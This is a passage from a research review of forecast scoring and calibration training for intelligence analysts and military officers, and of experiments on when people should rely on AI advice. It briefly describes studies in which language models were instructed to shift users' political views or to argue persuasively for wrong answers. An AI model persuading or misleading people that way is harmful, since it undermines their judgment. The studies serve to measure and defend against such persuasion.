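The volunteers signed up because they liked forecasting, chose which questions to answer, and could spend a week reading before answering. A staff officer doesn't choose which recommendations she gets, may have only ten minutes to assess them, and may face questions that have no agreed answer. Random assignment made the trained and untrained groups equally keen, so enthusiasm can't explain why the trained volunteers did better, but it doesn't show that the course would help people as much if they didn't want to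 take it.

Moore and colleagues admit that their forecasters were exceptionally educated, motivated and informed. They doubt that age or education explains the good calibration, because neither predicted performance well among the forecasters. But nearly all of the forecasters had degrees, so the comparison provides little evidence about people without one.

In their better reply, they say they expect people to be well calibrated when they have practice, clear questions and prompt feedback, but concede that these conditions are rare in everyday life. The designers of an exercise can at least write questions with deadlines and settled answers.

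Chang and colleagues defend their results by comparing their study with earlier research, much of which gave students with little interest in the task a single session on a narrow problem. Their forecasters worked for months on varied questions that intelligence agencies had judged relevant to national security. Because the course was so short and the questions so varied, the researchers regard the gains as a lower bound on what more intensive training could achieve. That may be too hopeful, because Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants gained almost nothing from their last ten sessions, and the tournament's course did not produce bigger gains as it grew.

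Starting from a comparison class would be the easiest part of the training to adapt for AI advice. Before looking at the details of a recommendation, an officer would ask how often the aid had been right about similar reports. The forecasters could look up how many clashes there had been in the South China Sea, but a new AI aid has no such record until someone tests it on cases with known outcomes.

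## Intelligence agencies that scored their forecasts

Intelligence analysts make forecasts all the time, but few agencies check how many came true. One Canadian unit did, and researchers have since scored forecasts by US agencies. Unlike the tournament volunteers, these forecasters were mostly professionals doing their ordinary work.

### A Canadian unit that kept count

Alan Barnes directed the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes strategic assessments for the Canadian government. He gave his analysts a set of terms for uncertainty, each with a numerical probability. "Very unlikely" meant 1 in 10, and "almost certain" meant 9 in 10. Analysts included the numbers in internal versions of their reports but not in the versions policymakers read. David Mandel, a behavioural scientist at Canada's defence research agency, explains in Policy Options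 that the numbers helped analysts remember what their words were supposed to mean. When the two men met, Barnes was already tracking how the forecast events turned out, and Mandel offered to do the statistics.

Mandel and Barnes found 3,881 judgments by 15 analysts in the division's reports from March 2005 to December 2011. A quarter of these explained past or current events, and 15% were conditional, such as "if X happens, Y is likely". They set both kinds aside and tried to score the rest.

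| Forecasts | Number |
|---|---|
| Unconditional forecasts | 2,315 |
| With a numeric probability | 1,943 |
| With a clear outcome as well | 1,562 |
| Left after removing team forecasts and incomplete records | 1,514 |

The 372 forecasts without a number used words like "could" or "might", which the unit considered too imprecise to translate into a number. Another 381 had a number but no clear outcome, usually because the analyst had described the event too loosely. Mandel and Barnes could score only 65% of the unconditional forecasts.

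It is fairly easy to score a forecast that two countries are very unlikely to start a war in the next six months. It is harder to score one that distrust will almost certainly stop a country and an armed group from forming a stronger alliance, because someone has to decide what counts as stronger. Two experts from outside the division made these decisions. As a check, both coded the same 50 forecasts and agreed on 90% of them.

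The analysts did very well. They put 94% of the forecasts on the right side of 50%, and their Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for someone who gave the base rate every time. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, senior analysts had assigned the higher probability to the one that happened about 95% of the time, compared with 91% for junior analysts.

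The analysts' limited miscalibration came mainly from underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident about harder forecasts and those more important to policymakers, whereas people in laboratory studies are usually overconfident about hard questions. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers. But the analysts rarely gave probabilities between 40% and 60%.

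These results depend partly on which forecasts Mandel and Barnes could score. When they included unclear outcomes and counted each as 0.5, the Brier score rose only to 0.090. But this method is lenient, because a forecast of 90% adds 0.16 to the total if the outcome is coded 0.5 and 0.81 if the event didn't happen. The coders also disagreed on 10% of the shared forecasts. This matters because analysts were on the wrong side of 50% only 6% of the time, though some of the disagreements may have involved unclear cases that the main analysis left out.

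Mandel and Barnes also showed that managers could correct much of the underconfidence without training anyone. They replaced each probability with a more extreme one, such as 90% for 75%. This cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They chose the replacements using the same forecasts they tested them on, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. The rule also turned 90% into 100%, so policymakers would have heard that every "almost certain" event was certain. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies not to copy the rule without studying their own forecasts.

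The analysts' good calibration doesn't seem to have come from scored feedback. Mandel and Barnes describe no programme of giving analysts their scores, and they discuss regular feedback as a possible way to make future forecasts less timid. In *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) review roughly a decade of this research and still recommend that agencies start tracking their accuracy. They found high accuracy and underconfidence whether or not analysts had attached numbers to their forecasts. Using numbers therefore probably didn't make these analysts accurate, although it made their forecasts much easier to score.

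### American forecasts with worse calibration

In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) studied 41 US intelligence reports that expressed uncertainty in words. They turned passages from the reports into 99 questions and posted them on a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies. They also asked five experienced analysts who had not written the reports to read them and estimate the probability that each report implied. One to four of these analysts answered each question.

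In their invented example, a report says "with moderate confidence" that a country will be at greater risk of widespread violence, and that it "cannot rule out" one group confronting another's militia. The reader has to estimate from this how likely it is that fighting between the two groups will kill at least 100 people within a week, before a set date. Readers' estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more on 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered.

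The resulting probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly too high. Of the 24 events that readers put at around 70%, only 8 happened, and of the 22 they put at around 50%, only 2 did. About 18 of the 99 events happened overall, so a forecaster who said 18% every time would have had a Brier score of about 0.15. The probabilities that readers took from the reports had a worse score of 0.25, according to *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (Mandel, 2019).

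Mandel doubts that these scores measure the reports at all. The readers gave their own forecast before reading each report, and he found a correlation of 0.52 between those forecasts and the probabilities they then attributed to the report. Readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also attributed more accurate probabilities to the reports. He concluded that Stastny and Lehner had in effect compared the market with five individual analysts, who were about as accurate as the market when they gave their own opinions.

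The readers also faced something close to a reliance decision, because they could revise their own forecasts after reading the report. When they moved towards the probability they thought the report implied, they became more accurate 72 times and less accurate 81 times. When they moved away from it, they became more accurate in 32 of 37 cases. Stastny and Lehner think that readers sometimes used the analysis in a report to reject its conclusion. An officer might likewise use an AI aid's explanation to reject its advice. But the readers chose when to disagree, and the reports appeared to overstate the chance of most events, so lowering a forecast would often have improved it.

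Miller (2021) examined older judgments about which countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons, taken from National Intelligence Estimates (the US agencies' joint assessments) written between 1957 and 1966. Close to 80% of the 199 judgments he could test were correct. According to his *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*, the share that were correct rose from 39% in 1957 to 56% in 1958 and 92% in 1960. Of the 14 things that the 1957 and 1958 estimates treated as certain, 6 happened, compared with 29 of 31 for 1960 to 1966.

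The early record may look worse than it was because the errors were related. Estimates from the 1950s repeatedly and wrongly predicted that allied and neutral countries such as Canada, Japan and Sweden would seek nuclear weapons. One mistaken belief about how quickly the weapons would spread could explain many of those errors.

Miller concludes that the agencies learned from their early failures. He considered other explanations, including President Kennedy's greater interest in the problem and the introduction of spy satellites, but the improvement came before Kennedy took office, and the satellites mostly photographed other countries' nuclear programmes. His account is plausible, but many of the forecasts covered ten years, so those made in 1957 could not all have been settled by 1960. Analysts may instead have learned by noticing that governments weren't taking the steps needed to build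 a weapon. If so, people can learn before the final outcome is known, but this provides little evidence about the effect of giving them scores.

### Why the studies disagree

The calibration index in the table is the $CI$ part of the Brier score (lower is better).

| Forecasts | Number | Who supplied the probability | Calibration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian reports, 2005–11 | 1,514 | The analysts | 0.016 |
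| US reports, 2012–14 | 99 | Later readers | 0.097 |
| US prediction market, same questions | 99 | Market participants | 0.047 |
| US nuclear estimates, 1957–58 | 43 | Miller, from the wording | 0.188 |
| US nuclear estimates, 1960–66 | 156 | Miller, from the wording | 0.012 |

The last two index values are calculated from Miller's raw data, which cover 194 of his 199 judgments. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a survey of nearly 2,000 national security officials, attributes the conflicting findings to small sets of forecasts from narrow groups of people. That surely explains part of the conflict, but different researchers also scored different things.

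The Canadian analysts wrote their own forecasts and assigned their own probabilities. For the American reports, Stastny and Lehner wrote the questions afterwards, and readers had to guess the probabilities. A question about 100 deaths in a week is much narrower than a warning about widespread violence, so a reader who gave both the same probability would overestimate the chance of the narrower event. Stastny and Lehner suspect that their questions were unusually difficult.

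Mandel and Irwin's review suggests that wording could account for some of the gap. They found that the Canadian forecasts were substantially less accurate when readers interpreted the verbal terms for themselves. The American analysts may therefore have been better calibrated than their reports appeared to be. To test this, researchers would need analysts in both countries to answer the same questions with numerical probabilities.

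### Forecasting platforms inside government

The market that Stastny and Lehner used opened in 2010 on a classified US network. Participants used points to buy and sell shares in possible events. If a share pays one point when North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a certain date, a price of 0.60 means the market's estimate of the chance is about 60%. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts in the market.

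The market gave participants clear feedback on real questions, much as the Good Judgment Project did. But Mandel points out that the market's participants volunteered, chose their topics and decided when to forecast, while an analyst writing a report usually gets an assigned topic and a deadline. So even if the market was more accurate, its record can't show whether feedback was the reason.

Hardly anyone used the forecasts. One official told Samotin and colleagues that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence estimates had cited the market while it ran. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, took over the programme and then handed it back to IARPA, which had helped launch it. IARPA's leaders decided that running a permanent system was outside their remit, and funding ended in 2020. The agencies did circulate the Good Judgment Project's training module,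 but none of the officials interviewed knew of any attempt to use forecasts made with the project's methods in finished reports.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 officials who knew about these projects and asked how new ones could survive past the research stage. The researchers linked 60% of the answers to bureaucratic politics, 56% to decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and 48% to doubts or ignorance about the methods' accuracy. Only 8% concerned difficulty of use or the lack of an explanation behind each number. Most interviewees had some connection to forecasting projects, so they may have been more sympathetic to them than their colleagues were.

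Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reported that the National Intelligence Council would try crowd forecasting again, and cited Britain's Cosmic Bazaar as evidence that such a platform could succeed. The British government launched Cosmic Bazaar in April 2020, and the office responsible for standards in intelligence assessment ran it. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies using it to forecast whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date, or how far covid infections would fall. In about a year, 1,300 people made more than 10,000 forecasts.

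By 2023 Cosmic Bazaar had about 2,000 forecasters, according to INFER (2023), a US forecasting programme that posed some of the same questions to its own participants. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) was seeking a supplier for a crowd-forecasting platform. Cosmic Bazaar has since closed, but Ingber reports in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies* that its work may resume through the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. Both governments got thousands of officials to make scorable forecasts, but neither platform lasted.

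### Why agencies avoid keeping score

Smith wrote in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969) that someone at every training course asked the CIA for its accuracy score, and he admitted that his answers were usually vague and unconvincing.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) found that 888,328 numeric forecasts from the Good Judgment Project became less accurate when rounded to match the language intelligence agencies use. This held for all three systems tested: phrases such as "we assess", which mark only two levels of probability; low, moderate and high confidence, which give three; and the official list of probability words, which gives seven. Many analysts argue that numbers would make their judgments look more rigorous than they are. The forecasters were volunteers answering precise questions, so the study doesn't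 prove that every analyst can tell 60% from 65%, but it is good evidence against discarding the distinction in advance.

Vague words can also mislead readers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", and he thought the odds were favourable.

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to score intelligence forecasts, but it doesn't have to stop an agency from scoring its own. The US market ran on a classified network, and its administrators could settle questions using secret reports as well as the news. In Policy Options, Mandel says agencies seldom track outcomes because it takes a lot of time.

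A warning can also change the event it predicts. If an analyst says an attack is 80% likely and the government prevents it, the warning counts as a poor forecast under a simple score. She could forecast what would happen if the government did nothing, but nobody can score that forecast if the government acts. Mandel and Barnes left out all conditional forecasts, so their results don't show how well analysts judge the effects of a policy.

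Fear of blame may be the hardest problem to solve. Samotin and colleagues cite reports that analysts fear probability estimates would count too heavily in their performance reviews and expose them to unfair criticism. Mandel and Barnes argue that a long record could protect agencies. An agency criticised for missing an attack may issue more warnings, then be criticised for false alarms and again become too reluctant to warn, a cycle Tetlock and Mellers call "accountability ping-pong". With a record of hundreds of forecasts, managers could see whether one failure was part of a pattern before changing how everyone works.

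### The same problems with reliance decisions

An officer whose promotion depends on her superiors' opinion might try to protect her record instead of finding out where she goes wrong if they can see her scores. Showing the scores only to her and her trainer could prevent this, but removing every consequence might also remove some of the motivation to do well. Mandel and Barnes suspect that having to answer to sceptical managers made the Canadian analysts more careful.

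Officers could also game the scoring by avoiding difficult questions, since a proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities only on the questions people answer. Participants in the US market could choose their topics, and Mandel and Barnes couldn't score Canadian analysts' forecasts that used "might". An officer could similarly delay a decision or pass it to a colleague. Trainers could prevent most of this by having every officer accept or override each recommendation, and give a probability that it is right, before anyone sees the outcome.

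Vague recommendations are as hard to score as vague forecasts. If an AI aid advises an officer to "consider strengthening the northern approach", no later event will show whether the advice was correct. Trainers could ask in advance a narrower question, such as whether the enemy will cross the northern bridge before dawn. But even if the enemy does, the crossing might be a feint, and the officer may have been right to keep the reserve in the south. If trainers leave out such cases, her score will mostly reflect the clearest decisions, and she may need the most help with the others.

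## Short calibration training for analysts and officers

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, avoided the problem of vague outcomes by asking officials mostly about facts he could check immediately. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, for example, he asked how likely it was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 officials made 63,130 judgments at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College and military schools in Canada and Norway. Nearly three-quarters were serving military personnel, and officers usually attend such colleges at about the rank of colonel. More than 90% of most classes took part, so unlike the tournaments, the study was not limited to volunteers who enjoyed forecasting.

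The officials were very overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true a little under 60% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to everything. They knew something about the subjects, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled the benefit. Friedman calculated that 96% of them would have scored better by being less certain about every judgment.

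The Brier score penalizes this kind of error heavily. If a statement has a 58% chance of being true, an official who says 90% should expect a score of 0.58 × 0.01 + 0.42 × 0.81, or about 0.35. Saying 60% would lower the expected score to about 0.24.

Some of the overconfidence probably arose because the questions were hard. A group of 775 people recruited online took the same survey as one War College class and were about as overconfident. The officers might have done much better on questions closer to their daily work. Friedman also concedes that officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision, so he treats the results as a measure of their first intuitions.

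### A two-minute warning

Friedman randomly assigned 689 officials to read a short briefing before the survey and 643 to start without it. The first group read that officials in earlier classes had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have scored better by being less certain. They spent an average of two minutes on the briefing, which also included a graph of the earlier classes' results.

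The briefed officials had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others. Their answers were also an average of 5 percentage points closer to 50%, roughly the difference between 78% and 73%. Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to this caution, although the margin of error ranges from 65% to well over 100%. Even after the briefing, the average official did worse than someone who answered 50% every time.

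The briefing was a warning based on other people's results. The colleges had agreed to take part in exchange for individual feedback for their students, but the students received it after the survey, too late to affect their scores. Friedman says he couldn't give standard calibration training, with feedback and a retest, because the officials were available for only one survey. His experiment shows that a warning can reduce overconfidence, but not whether scored feedback would do the same or whether the change lasted beyond the survey. He suggests repeated surveys to find out which kinds of training have lasting effects and which only prime people to be careful for a while.

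In Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), Friedman says the colleges later built the training into their core curricula. The colleges evidently found it useful, but nobody has reported whether their graduates are better calibrated.

### A course with practice and feedback

Kelly and Mandel tested a longer programme, a commercial online course, on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. Most were civilians, and the group averaged five years' experience. One of their organisations already used the course and had asked for an evaluation. The course takes three to four hours and has six video modules and six tests, with 200 general knowledge questions in total. After each test, learners see the correct answers, how their confidence compared with their results, and how earlier learners did.

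The course also teaches ways to check a stated probability. Suppose an analyst says she is 80% sure of an answer. She imagines choosing between a bet that pays $1,000 if her answer is right and a spin of a wheel that has an 80% chance of paying $1,000. If she prefers the wheel, she is less than 80% sure and should lower her figure. If she prefers the bet, she should raise it. She keeps adjusting until she has no preference. She then does a "premortem", in which she assumes her answer is wrong, thinks of reasons why, and adjusts again.

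The analysts took a test on the populations of large cities about a week before the course and again after finishing it, typically a day later. They judged 20 statements true or false, such as "New York has more people than Tokyo", and said how confident they were. For 20 other cities, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the population. A well-calibrated analyst's ranges would contain the right figure for about 18 of the 20.

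Before the course, the analysts were overconfident about their ranges and underconfident about the true-or-false statements. Afterwards they were much less overconfident about the ranges but even more underconfident about the statements. The reported averages imply that they finished at least about 14 percentage points overconfident on the ranges and at least about 12 points underconfident on the statements. These errors nearly cancel out when the two tasks are averaged, so the fall in overall overconfidence from 21 points to 1 makes the course look more successful than it was.

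The course did not improve accuracy on the true-or-false statements. The share of correct answers went from 80% to 76%, a statistically insignificant change. Kelly and Mandel hadn't expected an improvement, since the course doesn't teach facts about cities. More of the ranges contained the right figure after the course, but analysts can achieve that just by widening their ranges. Friedman overstates the result when he cites this study as showing that training improved analysts' accuracy.

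If the analysts had got better at judging how sure to be, they should have become more confident about the statements and less confident about the ranges. Analysts who improved on one task should also have tended to improve on the other, but Kelly and Mandel found no correlation. They concluded that the course had made analysts generally less confident without making them better at recognising when they were likely to be right.

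Every analyst took the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with. Some of the change could have come from taking a second test or from differences between the two sets of questions, although Kelly and Mandel had used an earlier experiment to match the sets. Friedman's study had a control group, but it tested only a warning, without the practice and feedback that Kelly and Mandel tested.

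### When "be less certain" is bad advice

Suppose a trainer tells two officers to lower their confidence by 10 percentage points. The first has been saying 90% when she is right 75% of the time, so her expected Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.19. The second has been saying 70% when he is right 80% of the time, so his worsens from 0.17 to 0.20. In a class with equal numbers of each, the advice helps half the officers but makes the average score slightly worse.

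Kelly and Mandel think the course's content may have pushed analysts toward lower confidence. The videos covered overconfidence much more than underconfidence, and described most people as overconfident, especially at first. The tables used to explain results had categories for slight and extreme overconfidence, but only for slight underconfidence. In the premortem, people consider only why they might be wrong.

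Kelly and Mandel expected the analysts to start out overconfident, even though forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit had been underconfident. They discovered the problem only because they happened to use two tasks with opposite biases. They would have concluded that the course worked very well if they had used only the ranges, or that it did harm if they had used only the statements.

Individual feedback should prevent this, because it shows each person which way to adjust. These analysts received it six times and still became more underconfident about the statements. They may have paid more attention to the videos than to their own results. Or the practice questions may have been harder for them than the city questions, so that they were overconfident during practice and learned a correction that didn't fit the final test. Kelly and Mandel suggest varying the difficulty of questions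 in both training and testing, which would help to settle this. They also advise organisations to find out whether their experts are overconfident or underconfident before buying a course.

### Warnings about AI

Friedman tells officials to think of likely outcomes as closer to 60% than 90%, and to apply the same correction to advice they receive from others. That might be sensible for advice from colleagues like those he surveyed. But if the recommendations an AI aid gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, an officer who treats them as 60% likely to be right will override a lot of good ones.

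Suppose an officer and an AI aid disagree on 100 questions with two possible answers, and the aid is right on 80 of them. The officer can't tell the aid's good recommendations from its bad ones, and accepts 90% of both. She is right 74 times, by accepting 72 good recommendations and overriding 2 bad ones. After a lecture on the dangers of AI, she accepts only 70% of both and is right 62 times. If the aid had been right on only 40 of the questions, the lecture would have raised her total from 42 to 46. The lecture wouldn't have taught her which recommendations to reject in either case.

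Warning officers about their own overconfidence could instead make them defer to the aid more often. Officers who receive both warnings might accept its advice about as often as before, but with less confidence in both its answers and their own.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested whether changing how an AI presents its advice makes people more selective or only more cautious. They gave 400 people recruited online two hard logic questions each from the US law school admission test. People answered, saw a language model's advice, which was wrong about half the time, and answered again. One group saw the plain advice. The other groups saw the advice with a reminder to verify the information, the advice with uncertain words highlighted, or only an argument for the answer, without the answer itself. The table covers cases where a person's first answer differed from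 the advice.

| Version of the advice | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and leaving the answer implicit both made people better at rejecting bad advice, but also seemed to make them reject more good advice. The second effect was not statistically significant on these questions, but it was clearer when the same people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. When the advice left out the final figure, the share who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, while the share who ignored bad advice rose from 15% to 43%.

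The reminder to verify is a counterexample, because people who saw it did better with both good and bad advice on the logic questions. The combined improvement was statistically significant, though neither improvement clearly was on its own, and the reminder didn't bring a similar improvement on the jars. Bo and colleagues also suspect that people would start to ignore a permanent reminder. A simple reminder can sometimes make people more selective, but results from two logic questions are weak evidence for relying on one in a headquarters.

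A warning may also work better when it describes a particular danger. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk with language models instructed to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that such models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. Their views shifted about half as much as those of people who saw no warning. Their general trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which was not statistically significant and suggests that they had not simply become suspicious of AI. But every model in the experiments was trying to persuade, so the experiments could not show whether the warning also leads people to reject impartial advice. Orchinik and Rand say researchers still need to find out how to reduce the influence of manipulative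 AI without losing the benefit of accurate AI.

More detailed explanations don't necessarily help people decide when to rely on AI. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 500 participants a series of cards about the risks of language models, in some cases with explanations of why the risks arise. The cards lowered trust in AI for health information more than a standard disclaimer did, but overall people felt no more confident about deciding when to rely on it. People who knew more about AI felt more confident with the cards than with the disclaimer, while people who disliked effortful thinking felt less confident. Zhou and colleagues measured only attitudes, not whether people made better decisions.

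In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review experiments on how people respond to AI errors and find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising, though Blanchard and colleagues say the evidence is still limited.

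Lower confidence also wouldn't necessarily fix another bias that Friedman found. He asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to about 100%, but across 280 pairs of questions like this they added up to 110%, apparently because people find it easier to think of reasons why a statement might be true than why it might be false. If an aid recommends moving the reserve north, the officer may look for reasons why it's right, and so trust the recommendation more than she would if someone had asked her about the southern bridge first. Trainers could check for this by asking half of the officers how likely the aid is to be right and the other half how likely it is to be wrong.

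Trainers could also adapt Friedman's briefing to show officers how earlier classes used the same aid. If those classes accepted too many of its recommendations about enemy movements but too few about supply, trainers could warn officers about both errors. The briefing would take only a few minutes, but trainers would first need scored decisions from earlier classes. They would also have to check the figures again whenever the developer updated the aid.

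## Experiments that taught people when an AI is right

In several recent experiments, people practised with an AI instead of being warned or briefed about it beforehand, and many found out after each decision whether it had been right. This is much closer to scoring an officer's reliance decisions, though most participants were students or people recruited online.

### Learning what an AI's confidence means

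In *Learning to Trust*, ZhaoBin Li and Mark Steyvers, cognitive scientists at the University of California, Irvine, tested whether people can learn to correct for an AI whose stated confidence is too high or too low. The 200 participants each completed 50 rounds, typically in about nine minutes. In each round, they watched coloured dots move on a screen for one second, then saw an AI's answer to which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence from 0 to 100%. They judged whether the answer was right, learned the result immediately, and earned a cent if their judgment was correct.

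The dot task was a cover story, since each colour had the same number of dots. Participants could learn nothing by looking at them and had only the AI's confidence to guide them. The AI was right half the time in all four versions of the experiment, but the relationship between its confidence and its accuracy differed in each.

| Version | Best rule | Correct, first 10 judgments | Correct, last 10 judgments |
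|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Accept above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Accept above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. In the last ten judgments, they accepted only 19% of them, and 92% of the right ones. So their discrimination improved, whereas in Stone and Opel's experiment with art slides, showing people a graph of their own calibration had not improved discrimination. Every group received feedback, so there was no comparison with people who received none, but participants had no other way to learn when to accept the AI's answers.

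However, Li and Steyvers made it easy to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones by its confidence. The difference in confidence was so large that someone who knew the best rule would have correctly judged whether the AI was right for 97% of its answers. If an AI aid is about as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, an officer can't learn to use its confidence this way, however long she practises.

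Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model of how a person turns the AI's stated confidence, $c$, into her own estimate, $v$, of the chance that it is right:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The term $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$ is zero when the AI's confidence is 50%, positive above that and negative below. Baseline trust, $b$, raises or lowers the person's estimate at every level of confidence. Sensitivity, $w$, determines how much her estimate changes when the AI's confidence changes. If $b$ is 0 and $w$ is 1, her estimate equals the AI's confidence.

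After each judgment, she calculates her prediction error, which is the difference between the result (1 if the AI was right, 0 if not) and her estimate. She changes $b$ by a fraction of this error, and $w$ by a fraction of the error multiplied by $\log\frac{c}{1-c}$. The same error therefore changes $w$ more when the AI's confidence was close to 0% or 100%.

Participants started with an average $b$ of 0.60 and an average $w$ of 0.69. At these values, a person thinks the AI is 65% likely to be right when it reports 50% confidence, and 89% likely when it reports 90%. If the AI reports 90% and is wrong, the prediction error is −0.89. With the average learning rates for the overconfident version, the person's estimate then falls to 82% for the next answer at 90% confidence and to 55% for an answer at 50%. By the end, after a few dozen results, the average values for this group imply estimates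 of about 99% at 90% confidence and 13% at 50%, which means participants learned to trust only the AI's most confident answers.

The reversed version was much harder. The AI was usually right when its confidence was low and usually wrong when it was high. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of participants still got no more than 60% of their judgments right, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The model estimated that the people who failed ended with a sensitivity very close to zero, meaning they had stopped treating high confidence as a sign that the AI was right but hadn't learned that it was probably wrong.

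An AI aid could behave this way, and might be most confident when it was most wrong, if an enemy planted many consistent false reports. Nearly half of a class might not discover this from 50 scored decisions. Telling students directly might work better, but Li and Steyvers didn't test that.

### When the AI argues back

Li and Steyvers' participants had no useful opinion of their own, and the AI gave them only an answer and a number. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Cameron Jones and colleagues, reports four experiments in which people who already had an answer discussed it with a language model.

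Participants answered 30 questions about physics, logic, probability and general facts, and said how sure they were. They then discussed five of the questions with the model, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, a helpful model always argued for the right answer, an unhelpful model always argued for the wrong one, and a mixed model did each half the time. On the fifth, the model always disagreed with the participant, and the table shows how many people switched to its answer.

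| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback after each answer | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Participant sure and right | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3 | Participant sure and right | No | 38% | | 48% |
| 4 | Participant sure, right half the time | Yes | 90% | 55% | |

The third experiment is the best test of feedback because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned who received it. Of the 420 students, about half talked with the model and the rest saw only a one-line hint. Without feedback, people followed the unhelpful model at least as often as the helpful one. With feedback, they followed the helpful model about three times as often.

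But in that experiment the model was always wrong on the fifth question, so everyone who switched gave up a correct answer. Feedback reduced these mistakes from 48% to 21% among people with the unhelpful model, but among people with the helpful model, the mistakes were more common with feedback (67%) than without it (38%). If the groups had been equal in size, 44% of people would have made the mistake with feedback and 43% without it.

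This is a harsh test, because someone who has seen a model get four out of four right has good reason to follow it, and in ordinary use an accurate model would usually be right the fifth time too. But participants seem to have learned from the feedback how much to rely on the model overall, which didn't protect them from its one bad answer. An officer who has used an accurate aid all week could make the same mistake.

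People also started out very willing to follow the model. In the fourth experiment, 83% of those who disagreed with it on the first question switched to its answer before they knew anything about its record. Jones and colleagues conclude that feedback mostly lowers people's trust in language models and seldom raises it. If officers start out the same way, scored practice may mainly show them how often they should reject the AI's advice.

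Knowing that a model is unreliable doesn't always stop people from following it. In the first experiment, participants rated the unhelpful model 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% switched to its answer on the fifth question. When people resisted a wrong answer but got no feedback, they didn't become more suspicious afterwards. In the third experiment, when a model without a confirmed record disagreed with people on one of the first four questions, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. People could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but they didn't trust the model less until someone confirmed its error. An officer who correctly overrides an aid and never hears what happened may therefore learn nothing about the aid.

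People who enjoyed effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, resisted best. Across the first three experiments, people one standard deviation higher on this trait were persuaded about 4 percentage points less often. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject got more questions right at first, but were no harder to talk out of their answers. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", though, so this is weak evidence about real experts.

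Confidence helped people keep their correct answers. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a model would persuade 82% of people to give up a correct answer if they were 50% sure of it, but 60% if they were 90% sure. However, 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Calibration training could therefore help or hurt. A trainee who learns to be less sure of everything, as Kelly and Mandel's analysts did, may be easier to talk out of a correct answer.

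In the third experiment, the one-line hint persuaded 17% of people on the last question, compared with 42% for a conversation. Feedback had a similar effect on both. People may need more training to resist an AI that can argue than one that only gives a recommendation. However, this model had been instructed to be as persuasive as possible, and an AI that made an unintentional mistake might defend it less well.

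### Other evidence on feedback

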